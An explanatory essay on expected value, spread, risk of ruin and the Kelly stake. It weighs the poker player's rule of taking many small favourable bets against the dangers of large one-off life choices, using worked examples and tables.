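# Many small bets with a large upside: the poker player's rule and its limits for one-off life choices

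## Expected value, spread, the number of bets and ruin

The expected value of a bet is its average result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The poker player's rule is to take every bet with a positive expected value, judge the decision rather than the result, and rely on many hands to average out the luck. Writers on business and decision-making recommend the same habit outside poker. *Poker, Speeding Tickets, and Expected Value*, on the blog Farnam Street, advises readers to care less about how often they are right than about how much they gain when they are. Jeff Bezos, in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, wrote that a ten per cent chance of a hundredfold payoff is worth taking every time, even though it will fail nine times out of ten.

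The rule fits some choices much better than others. Someone who sends a hundred job applications makes a hundred small bets. Each takes perhaps an hour, a refusal does no lasting harm, and one good job makes up for all the refusals. The odds on each are poor. Axios, in *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026), reported that recruiters process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, and Fortune (2026) reported about 254 applicants for every advertisement on the hiring platform Greenhouse. If each application had a 1-in-291 chance, independent of the others, a hundred would produce at least one job with probability 1 − (290/291)^100, or 29 per cent. An applicant who fails can send another hundred next month.

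Someone who puts all her savings into a restaurant makes one bet. It may well have a better expected value than the hundred applications together, but if the result is bad, she has no money left for a second restaurant.

### Edge and spread

A coin toss that wins 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. The edge is the expected profit per unit staked, here 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. The upside is the most the bet can gain (11), and the downside is the most it can lose (10).

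Spread is how far a typical result lands from the average, which none of these numbers measures. It is usually measured by the variance (the average squared distance from the expected value) or the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Both outcomes of the toss lie 10.5 away from 0.5, so its standard deviation is 10.5, which is 21 times its expected value, and a player who tosses only once will not notice the edge.

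### The ten-per-cent bet

The example used throughout is the ten-per-cent bet. The player stakes 1, with a 0.9 probability of losing it and a 0.1 probability of gaining 14. Advocates of bold bets like this combination of frequent small losses and rare large wins.

The expected value is 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.5, an edge of 50 per cent, which is very large by casino standards. The variance is 0.1 × (14 − 0.5)² + 0.9 × (−1 − 0.5)² = 18.225 + 2.025 = 20.25, so the standard deviation is 4.5. The rare win accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

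A player who wins k of n such bets has a total of 14k − (n − k) = 15k − n, and so is ahead when k is greater than n/15. The chance of exactly k wins follows the binomial formula, C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k wins among n bets.

After one bet the player has a 10 per cent chance of being ahead. After ten bets a single win is enough (15 − 10 = 5), so the player is behind only if all ten lose. The probability of that is 0.9^10 = 0.349, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of being ahead. After a hundred bets the player needs at least seven wins, because six give a loss (90 − 100 = −10) and seven a profit (105 − 100 = 5). The binomial probability of six or fewer wins is 0.117, so the player has an 88 per cent chance of being ahead.

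| Bets | Wins needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 5 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 88% | 50 | 45 |
| 324 | 22 | 98% | 162 | 81 |

The chance of being ahead does not rise smoothly with the number of bets. After 14 bets, one win is enough to put the player ahead, and the chance of at least one is 77 per cent. After 15, the player needs two wins, and the chance drops to 45 per cent. The chance still tends to rise over a longer series because of the law of large numbers, which the economist Paul Samuelson stated for favourable bets in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). By making enough bets, a player with a given percentage edge can be as nearly certain as he likes that his profit will be close to that percentage of the total he stakes. For the ten-per-cent bet, that means a profit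 of about half the money staked.

A player who starts with thirty losses is no more likely to win later bets, though people often misread this law as a promise that luck evens out. Those losses only matter less and less as the number of bets grows. If the bets are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 4.5 × √n, which keeps growing, but the law still holds because the expected total, 0.5 × n, grows faster. A bad result remains possible however long the series. A player who makes a hundred bets, each with a ten per cent chance of winning, will lose every one about once in 38,000 attempts.

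The series must be so long because wins are rare. Suppose a player wants the expected total to be two standard deviations above zero, a common threshold for a result that luck alone will seldom overturn. Then 0.5 × n must equal 2 × 4.5 × √n, which gives n = (2 × 4.5 / 0.5)² = 18² = 324. A bet with the same stake and expected value that wins 1 with probability 0.75 and loses 1 with probability 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the same calculation gives 12 bets. The player with the rare, large win therefore needs 27 times as many tries to be equally sure of a profit. At one try a week, 324 tries take a little over six years, while a founder who starts a company every five years would need 1,620 years.

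This assumes the player can keep paying the stakes. A player who starts with ten units goes broke within the first ten bets 35 per cent of the time, with or without an edge.

### Tries that differ and tries that fail together

The simplest form of the law also requires the bets to be alike and independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. Roulette spins meet both conditions, but job applications meet neither very well.

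Dalton and Groen, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, analysed a 2018 survey of unemployed Americans in *How do jobseekers search for jobs?* (2020). Applicants got about one interview for every six applications. Of those who had sent 21 to 80 applications, 31 per cent had received an offer, compared with 20 per cent of those who had sent 81 or more. Dalton and Groen suggest that people with poor prospects may apply more widely to make up for them, or that people in a hurry may choose their targets less carefully. *The Q1 2026 Job Search Trends Report* (2026) from Huntr, which makes job-tracking software, shows a similar pattern. Users who sent 11 to 20 applications got interviews from 9.25 per cent of them, while those who sent a hundred or more got interviews from 2.58 per cent. At those rates, twenty applications bring about 1.9 interviews and a hundred bring about 2.6. The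 exact rates may be unreliable, because Huntr sells tools for tailoring résumés and relies on users to log their own interviews. Still, the hundredth application is probably a worse bet than the tenth, so multiplying the odds of one careful application by a hundred will give too high an estimate.

Dependence between bets is a bigger problem than uneven odds, because it can prevent the results from averaging out at all. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a patient whose first course of antibiotics fails. The second course has a lower chance of working, since the bacteria may by then be resistant. In a job search, a weak CV or a recession may lower the chance of success for every application. Suppose an applicant's true chance per try is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 15 per cent, and he does not know which. His average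 chance is 10 per cent, so with the payoffs of the ten-per-cent bet the expected value is still +0.5. But if the true chance is 5 per cent, each try loses 0.25 on average, and a long series makes a loss nearly certain. Repetition averages out bad luck but does not correct a bad estimate of the odds, and outside games of chance people usually have only an estimate.

### Utility, ruin and choices that are hard to reverse

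Expected value counts every unit of money as equal. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued against this in 1738, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, with the example of a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. The same sums have different utility for the two men. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing.

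Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. A graph of utility against wealth is therefore a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 ducats adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000. By his formula, the lottery ticket is worth about 3,580 ducats to someone who owns 1,000 and about 9,540 to someone who owns 100,000.

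The same curve produces risk aversion, a preference for a surer option over a riskier one with the same or a higher expected value. Bernoulli imagined two players who own 100 ducats each and stake 50 apiece on an even game. The expected value of playing is zero, but the loss from 100 to 50 covers a steeper part of the curve than the gain from 100 to 150. By his reckoning, each player gives up the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by playing, while a player who owned 200 ducats would give up only about 6. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so when stakes are tiny beside a person's wealth, expected value and expected utility lead to almost the same choices. The job applicant can therefore reasonably ignore the curve, but the restaurant owner's stake is too large for that.

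Splitting a risk helps for the same reason. A merchant in Bernoulli's paper has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them all on one ship and 7,033 if he splits them between two, though the expected value is 7,200 either way.

Ruin is a loss after which no further bets are possible. For a poker player, it means losing the whole bankroll, the money set aside for betting. The risk of ruin is the probability that this happens at some point in a series of bets. A player can be ruined even with a large edge. If he stakes his whole bankroll ten times in a row on an even-money bet that wins three times in four, his expected final bankroll is about 58 times what he started with. All of that comes from the 5.6 per cent of cases in which he wins every time and holds 1,024 times his starting money, while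 in the other 94.4 per cent he has nothing. On Bernoulli's curve, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and he concluded that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", whatever the prize.

An irreversible choice is one that a person cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or loss. In the Amazon letter, Bezos compared such choices to one-way doors and advised making them slowly. He called most decisions two-way doors, which a small group can make quickly and reverse. Irreversibility and ruin often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A poker player who loses his whole bankroll is ruined, but he may save up another from his wages. A kidney donor cannot take the kidney back, but most donors go on living and making choices much as before.

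### One bet or many

Nearly every argument for expected value so far depends on making many bets. The dispute is over whether a rule that works over hundreds of bets has any bearing on a bet made once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with careers, marriages and homes. People choose these a few times at most, and the options and odds differ each time, so it is unclear why facts about long series of bets should govern these choices.

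A person who never repeats a decision still makes thousands of different ones, and these can average out much as repeated ones do if they are of similar size. Suppose a player makes a hundred ten-per-cent bets at a stake of 1 and a single one at a stake of 100. The hundred small bets have a combined standard deviation of 45, and the large one has a standard deviation of 450. The small bets alone leave the player ahead 88 per cent of the time, but adding the large one reduces this to 21 per cent. The overall result depends almost entirely on the large bet, and a person who has bet his savings is in much the same position, however many applications he sends.

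Four positions have formed around the question.

- Poker players, and the writers who borrow from them, hold that a person should take every bet with a positive expected value, above all the cheap ones with a large upside, because a lifetime of such bets is itself a long series.
- Specialists in bankroll management hold that the size of the stake comes first, since an edge is worth nothing to a player who has gone broke, and many of them work from the Kelly stake, the fraction of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest over a long series.
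- Samuelson, whose colleague refused one favourable coin toss but asked for a hundred, held that repetition cannot rescue a bet that a person would refuse singly at every level of wealth the series might bring.
- Some philosophers hold that a person may rationally treat a single large choice with more caution than its expected value suggests, and Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that such caution can remain reasonable even within a lifetime of other decisions, particularly when the stakes are high.

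## The case for taking many small bets with a large upside

Three people who once played poker for a living have made the case for favourable bets to general readers. Annie Duke won more than $4 million in tournaments and now writes and consults on decision-making. Nate Silver, better known for his election forecasts, published *On the Edge*, about professional risk-takers, in 2024. Cate Hall worked as a Supreme Court advocate, became the top-ranked woman in poker and co-founded a medical start-up before she wrote *You Can Just Do Things* (July 2026) with her husband, Sasha Chapin.

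In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Two things shape the course of your life* (2024), Duke says that only luck and the quality of a person's decisions determine how a life turns out. Nobody controls luck, so she tells people to work on their decisions and to stop judging them by their outcomes, which she calls "resulting". In *Practical Tools for Better Decisions*, an interview with Duke, Nussbaum gives the example of an even-money bet with a 75 per cent chance of success. It is a smart bet, but it still loses one time in four. If managers blame people for such losses, he adds, people learn to stick with the status quo.

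In *Embracing Uncertainty*, an extract from her book *Thinking in Bets*, Duke applies the same thinking to jobs and homes. She describes how fellow gamblers bet John Hennigan $30,000 that he would not last a month in Des Moines, Iowa. He begged to get out of the bet after two days. Duke argues that anyone who relocates for a job makes much the same bet without naming a sum, and that turning the job down is also a bet, because it gives up whatever the move would have brought.

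According to The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table*, Silver contends that people across society would be better off if they understood expected value and "the importance of low-probability, high-impact events". Mowshowitz's *Book Review* describes the habits Silver found in successful risk-takers, who include an astronaut and an explorer as well as gamblers. They take shots knowing the risks and are comfortable with failure.

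Hall goes furthest, saying in *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that "most people take too few risks" and so limit what they get out of life. In an earlier essay, *How to Be More Agentic*, she told readers to "court rejection" and, early in a career, to aim to be turned down for most of the jobs they apply for. She also recommends increasing one's "surface area for luck", which she did by meeting as many people in a new field as she could, with no particular purpose.

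All three describe bets that mostly worked out for them. People who made similar bets and lost are much less likely to write books about it, so these three careers are weak evidence for the rule, and the case for it has to rest on the reasoning behind it.

### Why cheap bets go untaken

In *Breaking Free from Analysis Paralysis* (2020), a chapter of *How to Decide*, Duke uses the poker term "freeroll" for a choice with an insignificant downside and a real upside. Her simplest example is a stranger who offers ten dollars for the right answer to a trivia question and asks for nothing if the answer is wrong. Applying to a college that will probably reject the applicant is close to a freeroll if the fee is small, and so is making an offer on a house priced 20 per cent above the buyer's limit. To identify a freeroll, she suggests asking what the worst outcome is and whether it would leave the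 person worse off than before. If the harm would be small, the person can decide quickly and spend the time saved on writing a good application.

Knowing the odds matters less when the possible loss is small and bounded. A bet breaks even when the probability of winning equals the stake divided by the stake plus the gain. For the ten-per-cent bet that is 1/15, or 6.7 per cent, so a player who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance but really has 6 loses money on average. If the gain were 999 times the stake instead of 14, he would need only one chance in a thousand. *Freerolls and Binds* (2022), by Duke and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, extends the idea to choices with no possible loss and recommends it to policymakers who cannot put probabilities on outcomes. Choosers who can lose nothing need not know how much they stand to gain. Duke's example to Nussbaum was face masks early in the COVID-19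 pandemic, when the benefit was uncertain but wearing one had almost no downside.

Few everyday bets are that free. It is also hard to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and someone who has never had a reply cannot know from experience which one she faces.

Duke thinks people leave such bets untaken because they dwell on the moment of rejection, which hurts but soon passes, and lose sight of the lopsided payoff. A college or a house also matters a great deal, so applying or making an offer feels dangerous, even though any large consequences would be good. She and Sunstein call this "freeroll neglect". Hall tells a similar story from poker. When she turned professional, her rivals spent nearly as much time studying with computer solvers as playing, in search of tiny advantages. She and two friends studied opponents' physical tells instead and did far better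 than she would otherwise have expected. Other professionals told them that tells were not real, and Hall suspects that they did not want to feel obliged to learn them.

This part of the argument depends on other people's reluctance, which can disappear. When applicants had to telephone a stranger or walk into an office, embarrassment kept many rivals away. Pressing a button on a job board takes no courage, and recruiters now receive hundreds of applications for each hire. The bet is still easy to make, but the odds have fallen because it is easy for everyone else too. Cold emails to busy people will also succeed less often if enough people take the advice to send them. Hall's better examples are requests that hardly anyone makes, such as writing to organisations that had advertised no vacancy and asking to lead them.

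People also learn from trying things, and Duke and Hall both treat this as part of the payoff. Duke says people discover their own tastes this way, and that least is at stake when they will soon face the same choice again, as with a restaurant meal or a first date. They can then make big decisions with better information. Hall learned from her round of meetings that she was bad at predicting which would be useful. Nearly all her most fruitful collaborations over three years came from meetings she had booked almost at random. According to the reading notes in sive.rs' *You Can Just Do Things*, she and Chapin also advise in their book asking people why they said no, without trying to change their minds.

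Refusals get easier to take with practice. In Clearer Thinking's *The good advice you least want* (2026), Hall recommended starting with requests that will almost certainly fail and where a refusal does no harm, like asking a restaurant for a free meal. Hall thinks rejection hurts because it is surprising, and someone who expects to be refused 99 times in 100 is not surprised. She dreaded asking acquaintances for favours to promote her book at first, but after a couple of hundred requests she no longer cared.

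### Two hundred emails

Those two figures, a 99 per cent refusal rate and a couple of hundred requests, can be used in a worked example. A freelance translator emails publishers that have not advertised for anyone. Each email takes 15 minutes, one in a hundred leads to a contract, and a contract is worth as much to her as 100 hours of her usual work.

The expected value of one email is 0.01 × 100 − 0.25 = 0.75 hours, an edge of 300 per cent on the quarter of an hour she stakes. Two hundred emails take 50 hours, and she can expect two contracts from them, worth 200 hours. She has a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of getting no contracts and losing the 50 hours, perhaps an hour a day over ten working weeks. A single contract would leave her 50 hours ahead, so she has an 87 per cent chance of coming out ahead. With only 50 emails the chance would be 39 per cent.

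Learning from early tries can matter as much as the number of tries. If she learns from her first 50 emails how to write one that is twice as likely to succeed, and writes the other 150 that way, her chance of getting at least one contract rises from 87 to 97 per cent.

The weak point is the estimated one per cent success rate. If the true rate is one in 500, each email loses her 0.05 hours on average and she should not be sending them. She could not tell which rate is right from the first few dozen emails, since nearly all of them fail either way. Two hundred straight refusals would be better evidence, because they have a 13 per cent probability at the higher rate and a 67 per cent probability at the lower one. If she began by thinking the two rates equally likely, she should now put the odds at five to one in favour of the lower rate, and either change her letter or stop. Telling her only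 to keep going and ignore results would be bad advice at that point.

The arithmetic also leaves out the publishers' time and the risk to the sender's reputation. In a small trade, publishers may know one another, and the one who gets the two hundredth letter may already have heard about the first. Hall himself advises asking for unreasonable things while trying "not to be a jerk in the process".

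### How long luck hides an edge

The translator's edge is much larger than a good poker player's, which is so small that luck can hide it for months. Players usually measure profit in big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Suppose a player averages 4 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard deviation of 80. By the calculation that gave 324 tries for the ten-per-cent bet, his expected profit reaches two standard deviations after (2 × 80 / 4)² = 1,600 blocks of a hundred hands, or 160,000 hands. At 60 to 80 hands an hour, that takes at least 2,000 hours at a single table, about a year of full-time work. After 10,000 hands, he still has a 31 per cent chance of being behind.

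People arguing about poker often cite a much smaller number, about 1,500 hands. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) concluded in *Beyond Chance?* that skill outweighs luck after that many. They bought a year of records from a large poker site, covering more than 600,000 accounts and 456 million player-hands (one player dealt into one hand). They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months by win rate divided by its standard error, so that a lucky streak over a few hands counted for little. Then they drew random hands that the best 1 per cent and the worst 1 per cent had played in the second six months and compared the two groups' winnings, repeating this 25,000 times for each length of series.

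Their cut-off came from a model in which skill decides who finishes ahead with probability π and a fair coin decides otherwise, so the better player leads with probability π + (1 − π)/2. Skill outweighs luck when π is more than one half, which means the better player leads more than 75 per cent of the time. The best players reached 75 per cent against the worst after 1,471 hands. They were behind 29 per cent of the time after 1,000 hands and 4 per cent after 10,000.

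The two figures differ because they are for different comparisons and different levels of confidence. It takes 1,500 hands to tell very good players from very bad ones at odds of three to one, and 160,000 to tell a modest winner from a player who breaks even at odds of more than forty to one. The table gives both comparisons at both levels of confidence. The first row uses the standard deviation implied by the results of Potter van Loon and colleagues, about 85 big blinds per hundred hands for each player, and the second row keeps the standard deviation of 80.

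| Comparison | Average gap per 100 hands | Hands until the better side leads 75% of the time | Hands until the expected lead is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% against worst 1% (Potter van Loon and colleagues) | 21.2 big blinds | 1,471 | about 13,000 |
| A player who wins 4 per 100 hands, against breaking even | 4 big blinds | about 18,000 | 160,000 |

Legislators and judges, who in many countries have to decide whether poker is a game of skill, can reasonably use the low figure. It does not help a player deciding whether to quit his job, because he does not know which group he belongs to. Even players in the best tenth in the first six months had only a 21 per cent chance of being there again in the second six. Most people never come near either number of hands. Half of the accounts played 71 hands or fewer at the stakes the researchers covered, and only 32 per cent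 of all accounts made a profit after the site's commission.

This is the best argument for Duke's warning about resulting. If a year's profit is mostly luck, a player who changes his game after every bad week is reacting to noise. But a losing player can use the same reasoning to excuse himself indefinitely. Duke knew about self-serving bias from her doctoral work in cognitive science, but she said in Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Duke on Poker, Probabilities, and How We Make Decisions* (2020) that at the table she still found it easy to credit her wins to skill and blame her losses on luck. Poker players can at least check their decisions against a solver, which calculates the best strategy regardless of how the hand turned out. Nobody has a solver for careers, so someone who ignores the result of a career move has little but her own opinion to judge the decision by. Good habits at the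 poker table may not carry over to other decisions either. Duke recalled players who beat strong opponents and then went straight to the craps table and lost the money at a game with a negative expected value.

### Winning often and losing money

Some poker players do badly because they are too keen to win individual hands. Across roughly 27 million hands of online poker, players who won a larger share of their hands tended to make less money, especially at small stakes, where players had trouble weighing frequent small gains against occasional large losses. A player who keeps going with weak cards wins many small pots but occasionally loses a very big one.

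Whoever takes the other side of the ten-per-cent bet gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 14 with probability 0.1, for an expected value of −0.5. He has a 53 per cent chance of winning all of the first six rounds, and he may well think he has found an easy way to make money. A person who never asks for anything awkward is in a similar position. Each time, she avoids a small embarrassment that she would have noticed. She never sees the job or friendship she would have gained on the hundredth try, so she doesn't count it as a loss.

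The pattern of wins and losses does not determine whether a bet is good, though. Silver's example of a sensible risk is arriving at the airport with little time to spare, which saves a little time on most trips and occasionally leads to a missed flight. A traveller who arrives 40 minutes later for each of 50 flights saves 33 hours, so she is well ahead even if this makes her miss one flight and lose six hours. Silver defends the habit by arguing that missing a flight is usually tolerable. Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is worth calculating, but notes that nobody would tell a skydiver he isn't jumping enough because he is still alive.

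A lottery ticket has the opposite pattern, a tiny loss against an enormous gain, but Duke uses it as a warning even though it resembles the bets she recommends. Silver reports that American state lotteries keep about 35 cents of each dollar on average, so someone who spends $20 a week for forty years will stake $41,600 and lose about $14,500 of it on average. Duke also warns about the free doughnut at the office, which does no harm once but a good deal of harm if the same person says yes to every treat. She suggests asking what would happen if one made the same choice over and over. The translator's emails pass this test, because repetition brings her results closer to the average, and the average is good.

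### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan likes much of this advice. Reviewing Hall's book in 2026 on his blog, Bet On It, he endorsed courting rejection and being willing to look stupid, since hardly anyone in a large anonymous society will notice. He also says he made many of his friends by going out of his way to meet people. But he worries about agency as a general trait, which Hall defines as the capacity to see and act on options that other people overlook. Someone who has learned to ignore convention can do herself great harm as well as great good, so high agency makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. His example is Hall herself, who spent three years as a heavy drug user after her successes in law and poker.

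Hall regards addiction as the opposite of agency because it takes away every option but one. Caplan thinks this is the kind of excuse she tells her readers to give up. He argues that neither a lawyer who hates his job nor a drug user is a prisoner. His view relies on a belief in literal free will that many readers will not share. I think even a sceptic should agree with Hall about her years of addiction, since she spent two and a half years trying to get sober before she managed it, which is hard to describe as just doing what she wanted.

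Hall's answer applies less to how an addiction begins, when a person still has all her options. She says that without LSD she might still be a lawyer in Washington, so by her account a willingness to try drugs brought her a large gain, but drugs also brought her worst loss. Caplan's point about spread therefore holds even if Hall is right about what addiction is. People who try more unusual things will more often come across the few that take away their ability to choose.

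Duke's question about repetition reveals part of this danger. A single dose may look like a small, bounded loss, but each dose can make the next one more likely, so the tries are not independent and the total loss has no obvious limit. Cold emails don't carry this risk. Hall and Caplan also both think it matters who is acting. Hall told Asterisk that agency becomes a good thing in people who are conscientious and want good things for the world. Caplan would trust the maximum dose only to people very low in neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions.

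Besides sending emails, Hall's list of risks worth taking includes joining a start-up instead of a large company, and leaving a partner of two years without knowing whether anyone better will come along. She may be right about both, but embarrassment isn't the main reason people hesitate over them, and if either goes badly, they lose much more than a quarter of an hour.

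## The case for protecting the bankroll first

Professional gamblers consider the size of the stake as well as the edge, and in their view a good bet at the wrong size is a bad bet. A player who puts his whole bankroll on the ten-per-cent bet has an edge of 50 per cent but a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Duke and Hall mostly avoid this problem because they recommend stakes too small to hurt, such as an hour's work or a moment's embarrassment. Joining a start-up or moving across the country puts more at risk, so a person considering it also needs to know how much is too much. Poker players and mathematicians have worked out fairly exact answers for money.

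### How often a winning player goes broke

Mitchell (2026), in *Poker Bankroll Management*, simulated 20,000 poker careers of up to a million hands each. Every player won 4 big blinds per hundred hands on average, with a standard deviation of 80. Of the players who started with 20 buy-ins of 100 big blinds each, 8.1 per cent went broke, compared with 2.3 per cent of those who started with 30 buy-ins and 0.23 per cent of those who started with 50.

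A short formula gives nearly the same results:

risk of ruin = exp(−2 × win rate × bankroll ÷ variance)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The win rate and variance must cover the same number of hands. Twenty buy-ins are 2,000 big blinds, so the exponent is −2 × 4 × 2,000 ÷ 6,400 = −2.5, and exp(−2.5) is 8.2 per cent.

The bankroll appears in the exponent because the chances of successive losses multiply. To lose 40 buy-ins, a player must first lose 20 and then lose another 20. Doubling the bankroll therefore squares the risk, which falls from 8.2 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving the win rate instead raises the 8.2 per cent risk to its square root, 28.7 per cent. A larger standard deviation also raises the risk. If the player kept his original win rate but moved to a game with a standard deviation of 100, his risk with 20 buy-ins would be 20 per cent.

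| Bankroll | Wins 4 per 100 hands: simulated | Formula | Wins 2 per 100 hands: simulated | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buy-ins | 8.1% | 8.2% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 30 buy-ins | 2.3% | 2.4% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| 50 buy-ins | 0.23% | 0.19% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 100 buy-ins | none of 20,000 | 0.0004% | 0.20% | 0.19% |

Most of the players who went broke did so early. With 20 buy-ins, 7.2 per cent were broke within 100,000 hands. A player with this win rate needs about 160,000 hands before his expected profit is two standard deviations above zero, so many of them lost everything before their results could have shown that they were good.

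Mitchell assumed the inputs rather than measuring them on real players. His players never lose their temper, never get better or worse, and never take money out. The last assumption matters a great deal to anyone who lives off the game. If a player wins 4 big blinds per hundred hands and steadily spends 2 of them, his bankroll grows like that of a player who wins 2, so with 20 buy-ins his risk of going broke is about 28 per cent instead of 8. If he spends everything he wins, the exponent is zero and he will eventually go broke, however well he plays.

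The simulation also leaves out the usual defence of moving to a smaller game after losses. Suppose the player with 20 buy-ins halves his stakes for good if he ever falls to 10. The chance of falling that far is 28.7 per cent. He then has 20 buy-ins for the smaller game, and if he wins at the same rate there, his chance of losing those is 8.2 per cent. His overall chance of going broke is therefore 2.4 per cent, the same as if he had started with 30 buy-ins and never moved. However, he earns half as much per hand after moving down.

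Tournaments are much riskier. In Mitchell's model, a tournament player wins a prize 15 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 20 per cent on his entries, with a standard deviation of 6.25 buy-ins per tournament. Even with 100 buy-ins, 21.5 per cent of these players went broke within 5,000 tournaments. It would take about 3,900 tournaments for the expected profit to reach two standard deviations, or seven and a half years for a professional who enters ten a week.

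For this tournament player the formula gives 36 per cent. That is too high because the formula is based on a bell curve, in which gains and losses are spread equally. A tournament player can lose only one buy-in at a time, and most of the variation in his results comes from rare large prizes. The ten-per-cent bet is lopsided in the same way, so it needs an exact calculation.

### The ten-per-cent bet, one unit at a time

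Suppose a player stakes one unit on the ten-per-cent bet again and again, whatever his bankroll. Let x be the probability that he ever falls one unit below where he is now. With probability 0.9 he loses the next bet and falls one unit at once. With probability 0.1 he gains 14, and then he has to fall 15 units to end up one below his starting point. Each of those 15 steps down has probability x, so

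x = 0.9 + 0.1 × x^15.

One solution is x = 1, which would mean certain ruin. For a bet with a positive expected value, the smaller solution is correct, and here it is about 0.9387. This is the chance that the bankroll ever falls one unit below its current level. To go broke, a player with B units must fall to a new low B times, so his risk of ruin is x^B. That is 53 per cent with 10 units, 4.2 per cent with 50 and 0.18 per cent with 100.

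A player who starts with ten units and repeatedly makes a bet with a 50 per cent edge is more likely than not to go broke. The chance of going broke within the first ten bets is 35 per cent, about two thirds of the total risk.

The even-money bet that wins three times in four has the same stake and the same expected value of +0.5. A player who starts with ten units and makes that bet repeatedly has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of ever going broke. The difference in the risk of ruin comes entirely from the spread of outcomes. Advocates of bold choices most like bets that lose often and occasionally win a lot, and those bets need the largest bankroll.

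### The Kelly stake

Always staking one unit is crude, because the same stake may be too much for a player with 10 and too little for a player with 1,000. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), by the mathematician Edward Thorp, describes two extremes. Staking everything on every favourable bet gives a gambler the largest expected bankroll, but after enough bets he will almost certainly be broke. He can minimise his risk of ruin by making the minimum bet every time, but then he will hardly win anything.

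John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had found a stake between the two in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private but unreliable telegraph wire and can still bet at even money. Kelly asked what fraction of his capital the gambler should bet to make it grow fastest.

When a player stakes a fraction of his bankroll on each bet, each result multiplies the bankroll. If he gains 50 per cent and then loses 50 per cent, he has 1.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of what he started with, although his average return was zero. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies. Over a long series, the logarithm of the bankroll therefore grows per bet by close to the expected logarithm of the factor by which a single bet multiplies the bankroll.

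Suppose a bet wins b units per unit staked with probability p and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. A player who stakes a fraction f of his bankroll multiplies it by 1 + bf when he wins and by 1 − f when he loses. The expected logarithm is

g(f) = p × log(1 + bf) + q × log(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f) = 0.

Multiplying out gives pb(1 − f) = q(1 + bf), and since p + q = 1 this simplifies to pb − q = bf. The Kelly stake is therefore

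f = (bp − q)/b.

Gamblers remember the rule as edge divided by odds. For the ten-per-cent bet, that is 0.5/14, or 3.6 per cent of the bankroll. The even-money bet that wins three times in four has the same edge but odds of 1, so its Kelly stake is 50 per cent. For a given edge, a larger upside calls for a smaller stake.

The next table gives the results of different stakes on the ten-per-cent bet. The typical result is the median, which is the bankroll of a player who wins ten of a hundred bets.

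| Share of bankroll staked each time | Growth per bet | Typical bankroll after 100 bets (start = 1) | Average bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (half the Kelly stake) | +0.61% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3.6% (the Kelly stake) | +0.78% | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 8% | about 0 | 1.0 | 51 |
| 10% | −0.73% | 0.48 | 132 |
| 20% | −6.7% | 0.001 | 13,781 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions once the stake passes 3.6 per cent. With a 50 per cent edge on every bet, a player who stakes 10 per cent of his bankroll each time has, on average, 132 times his starting money after a hundred bets. But the typical player has lost more than half his money, and nearly all of the average comes from a few players who win far more than ten bets.

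Thorp gives the same result for a coin that wins 53 per cent of the time at even money, where the Kelly stake is 6 per cent of the bankroll. If the player stakes more than about 12 per cent, his bankroll will eventually shrink towards nothing, though he may have some fast wins on the way. Ziemba and MacLean conclude in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that nobody should ever stake more than the Kelly fraction, since growth and safety both fall beyond it.

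The rule also forbids staking the whole bankroll on any bet that could lose it, because the logarithm, like Bernoulli's utility, falls without limit as the bankroll approaches zero. At even money with a 99 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is still only 98 per cent of the bankroll. If the woman who puts all her savings into a restaurant has a 60 per cent chance of doubling them and a 40 per cent chance of losing them, the Kelly stake would be a fifth of her savings.

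The bankroll of a cook who opens a restaurant includes her savings and the wages she could earn by going back to someone else's kitchen. A 30-year-old with a trade can rebuild her savings, so she can reasonably stake a larger share of them than a 60-year-old can. She still has to count everything the restaurant might cost her, including any loans she has guaranteed and the wages she gives up while running it.

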